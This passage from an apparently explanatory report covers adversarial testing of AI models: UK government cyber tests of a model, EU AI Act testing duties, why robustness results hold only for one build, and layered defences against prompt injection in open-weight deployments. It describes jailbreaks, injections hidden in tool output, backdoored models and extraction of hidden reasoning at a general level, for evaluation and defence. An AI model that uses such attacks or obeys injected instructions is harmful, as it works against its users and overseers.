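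UK AISI used the same approach in a test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network without a planted route for attackers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the public product.

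Capability results affect the release decision because a jailbreak does more damage when the model is more capable. A jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol does less damage than an equally easy jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra needs stronger safeguards even if both models have the same attack success rate.

Particular findings are harder to trace to particular fixes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before deployment. According to РБК-Украина's *GPT-6 Astra прошла самый сложный кибертест британского правительства*, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that stricter cyber safeguards were in place at launch. The test may have prompted those safeguards, or OpenAI may have planned them anyway.

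UK AISI's access to new models came into doubt in September 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until US authorities judged them secure. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 at release.

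The US government then changed course. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra is further evidence that the institute has regained access, at least to OpenAI's models.

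UK AISI could lose its access to models, since it depends on voluntary agreements and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, has no legal power to make a company share a model. When a reporter asked how long the new access would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Because access is not guaranteed, a buyer cannot infer anything about a model from the lack of a government test.

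### What the law requires

The European Union requires adversarial testing for the most powerful models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

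Article 55 does not specify an attack suite, attempt budget or maximum attack success rate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers may sign to show that they comply, adds some detail. Signatories promise to set their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that describes how it meets the code and a California law on AI transparency.

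Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It uses "robustness" mainly to mean resistance to errors and faults, and covers attacks under "cybersecurity". Providers must take suitable measures against threats such as poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article requires an "appropriate" level of protection but doesn't define it as a score. The European Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

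The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. A loan company that bought an image or text classifier in 2026 therefore could not assume that the seller had tested it to meet Article 15.

### Why a result belongs to one build

A model's name may not identify which version a tester attacked. In August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its coding product Codex kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two by month of release, but an attack success rate published for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could be for either version.

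Further training can make a model more or less robust. LLMON training made IBM's models more resistant to attack, whereas many of the models that Hughes and colleagues backdoored became easier to jailbreak. A fine-tuned model can lose robustness and still perform well on the task its developer cared about.

Compression usually rounds the weights to fewer distinct values. A network with one input and two ReLU units shows what can go wrong:

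> Before rounding: 1 + ReLU(104x) − ReLU(106x)
>
> After rounding to the nearest ten: 1 + ReLU(100x) − ReLU(110x)

The original and rounded networks both give a score of 1 at x = 0, so an ordinary test there finds no difference. For positive x, the original network's score is 1 − 2x, which reaches zero at 0.5, while the rounded network's score is 1 − 10x, which reaches zero at 0.1. An attacker can therefore flip the rounded network's label with a change one fifth as large. The score falls faster after rounding because the two units no longer nearly cancel. Rounding may do no harm in other networks, and only a new attack test can distinguish these cases.

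The system prompt also affects test results and is easier to change than the weights. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt than it did through the API with no system prompt. Customers who build on the API have to write equivalent instructions or accept weaker handling of these requests.

New tools give an attacker new places to hide instructions and new actions to trigger. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, resisted every injection in one coding environment, but some succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. A company that tested a model as a coding assistant and later lets it control a desktop has no relevant test result for desktop use.

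A change in safeguards matters as much as a change of model, though the two are often hard to separate. OpenAI tested whether attackers could extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an average attack success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Since both the model and the safeguards changed, the figures do not show how much each contributed. Resistance to one attack also does not carry over to others. OpenAI found regressions against jailbreaks in the same GPT-6.2 release.

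A sensible rule is to repeat every test that involves the part that changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning and compression | The whole suite, on the model alone and with safeguards, plus ordinary tasks and over-refusal |
| New system prompt | Jailbreak, injection and over-refusal tests with the new prompt |
| New tool or data source | Injection tests that place attacks in the tool's output and aim at its actions |
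| New filter or monitor | Tests of the whole system; results for the model alone remain valid |

The tester can start with the fixed suite and add adaptive attacks if the change is large or gives an attacker new options. OpenAI appears to follow a similar practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on an October update to two existing models, has its own sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection, and so does the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra.

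European law contains a weaker version of this rule. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", and signatories of the code of practice promise to update their report on a model when changes such as further training or new tools undermine its safety case. Deciding whether a change is large enough to require either step is difficult without first running the tests.

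### Deploying an open-weight model

A company that downloads an open-weight model does not get the protections that surround a hosted product. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes some of these protections. Google runs the agent's code in isolated virtual machines, scans web pages and emails for prompt injections before the model plans its next step, and limits the links the agent may open. Other components inspect commands before they run and ask the user to confirm high-impact actions. Google adds these layers because system prompts alone cannot solve prompt injection.

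A company that hosts an open-weight model has to build or buy its own safeguards. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, argues in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that these companies want to know the model is reasonably aligned by default. Without good filters, the model's default behaviour is their only protection, and in Gray Swan's tracker that behaviour was poor for several open-weight models.

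The model's own robustness still matters after a filter is added. If the filter catches 95% of injections, a model that follows 60 of 100 injections would still allow 3 successful attacks, while a model that follows 3 of 100 would allow 0.15 on average. This calculation assumes that the filter and the model fail independently, but an attacker can look for text that gets past both. The buyer should therefore attack the complete system as well as each part.

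The buyer also can't rely on the reputation of a related model. OpenAI warns that a model trained on another model's outputs can learn the original's advanced capabilities without inheriting its safeguards. An open-weight model trained this way needs its own attack tests, even if the original is well protected.

Legal responsibility can also pass to a company that builds on another developer's model. An open licence does not exempt a high-risk system from the AI Act, so a company that builds a loan-screening system on a free model and markets it under its own name takes on the provider's duties under Article 15. The duties under Article 55 usually stay with the original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Most fine-tuning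 uses far less, but it can still weaken a model's safety training.

Open weights give the buyer some advantages in testing. The buyer can check a downloaded file's hash to confirm that it hasn't changed, whereas a hosted model may change while keeping its name. The buyer can also run white-box attacks, which customers of a closed model cannot run.
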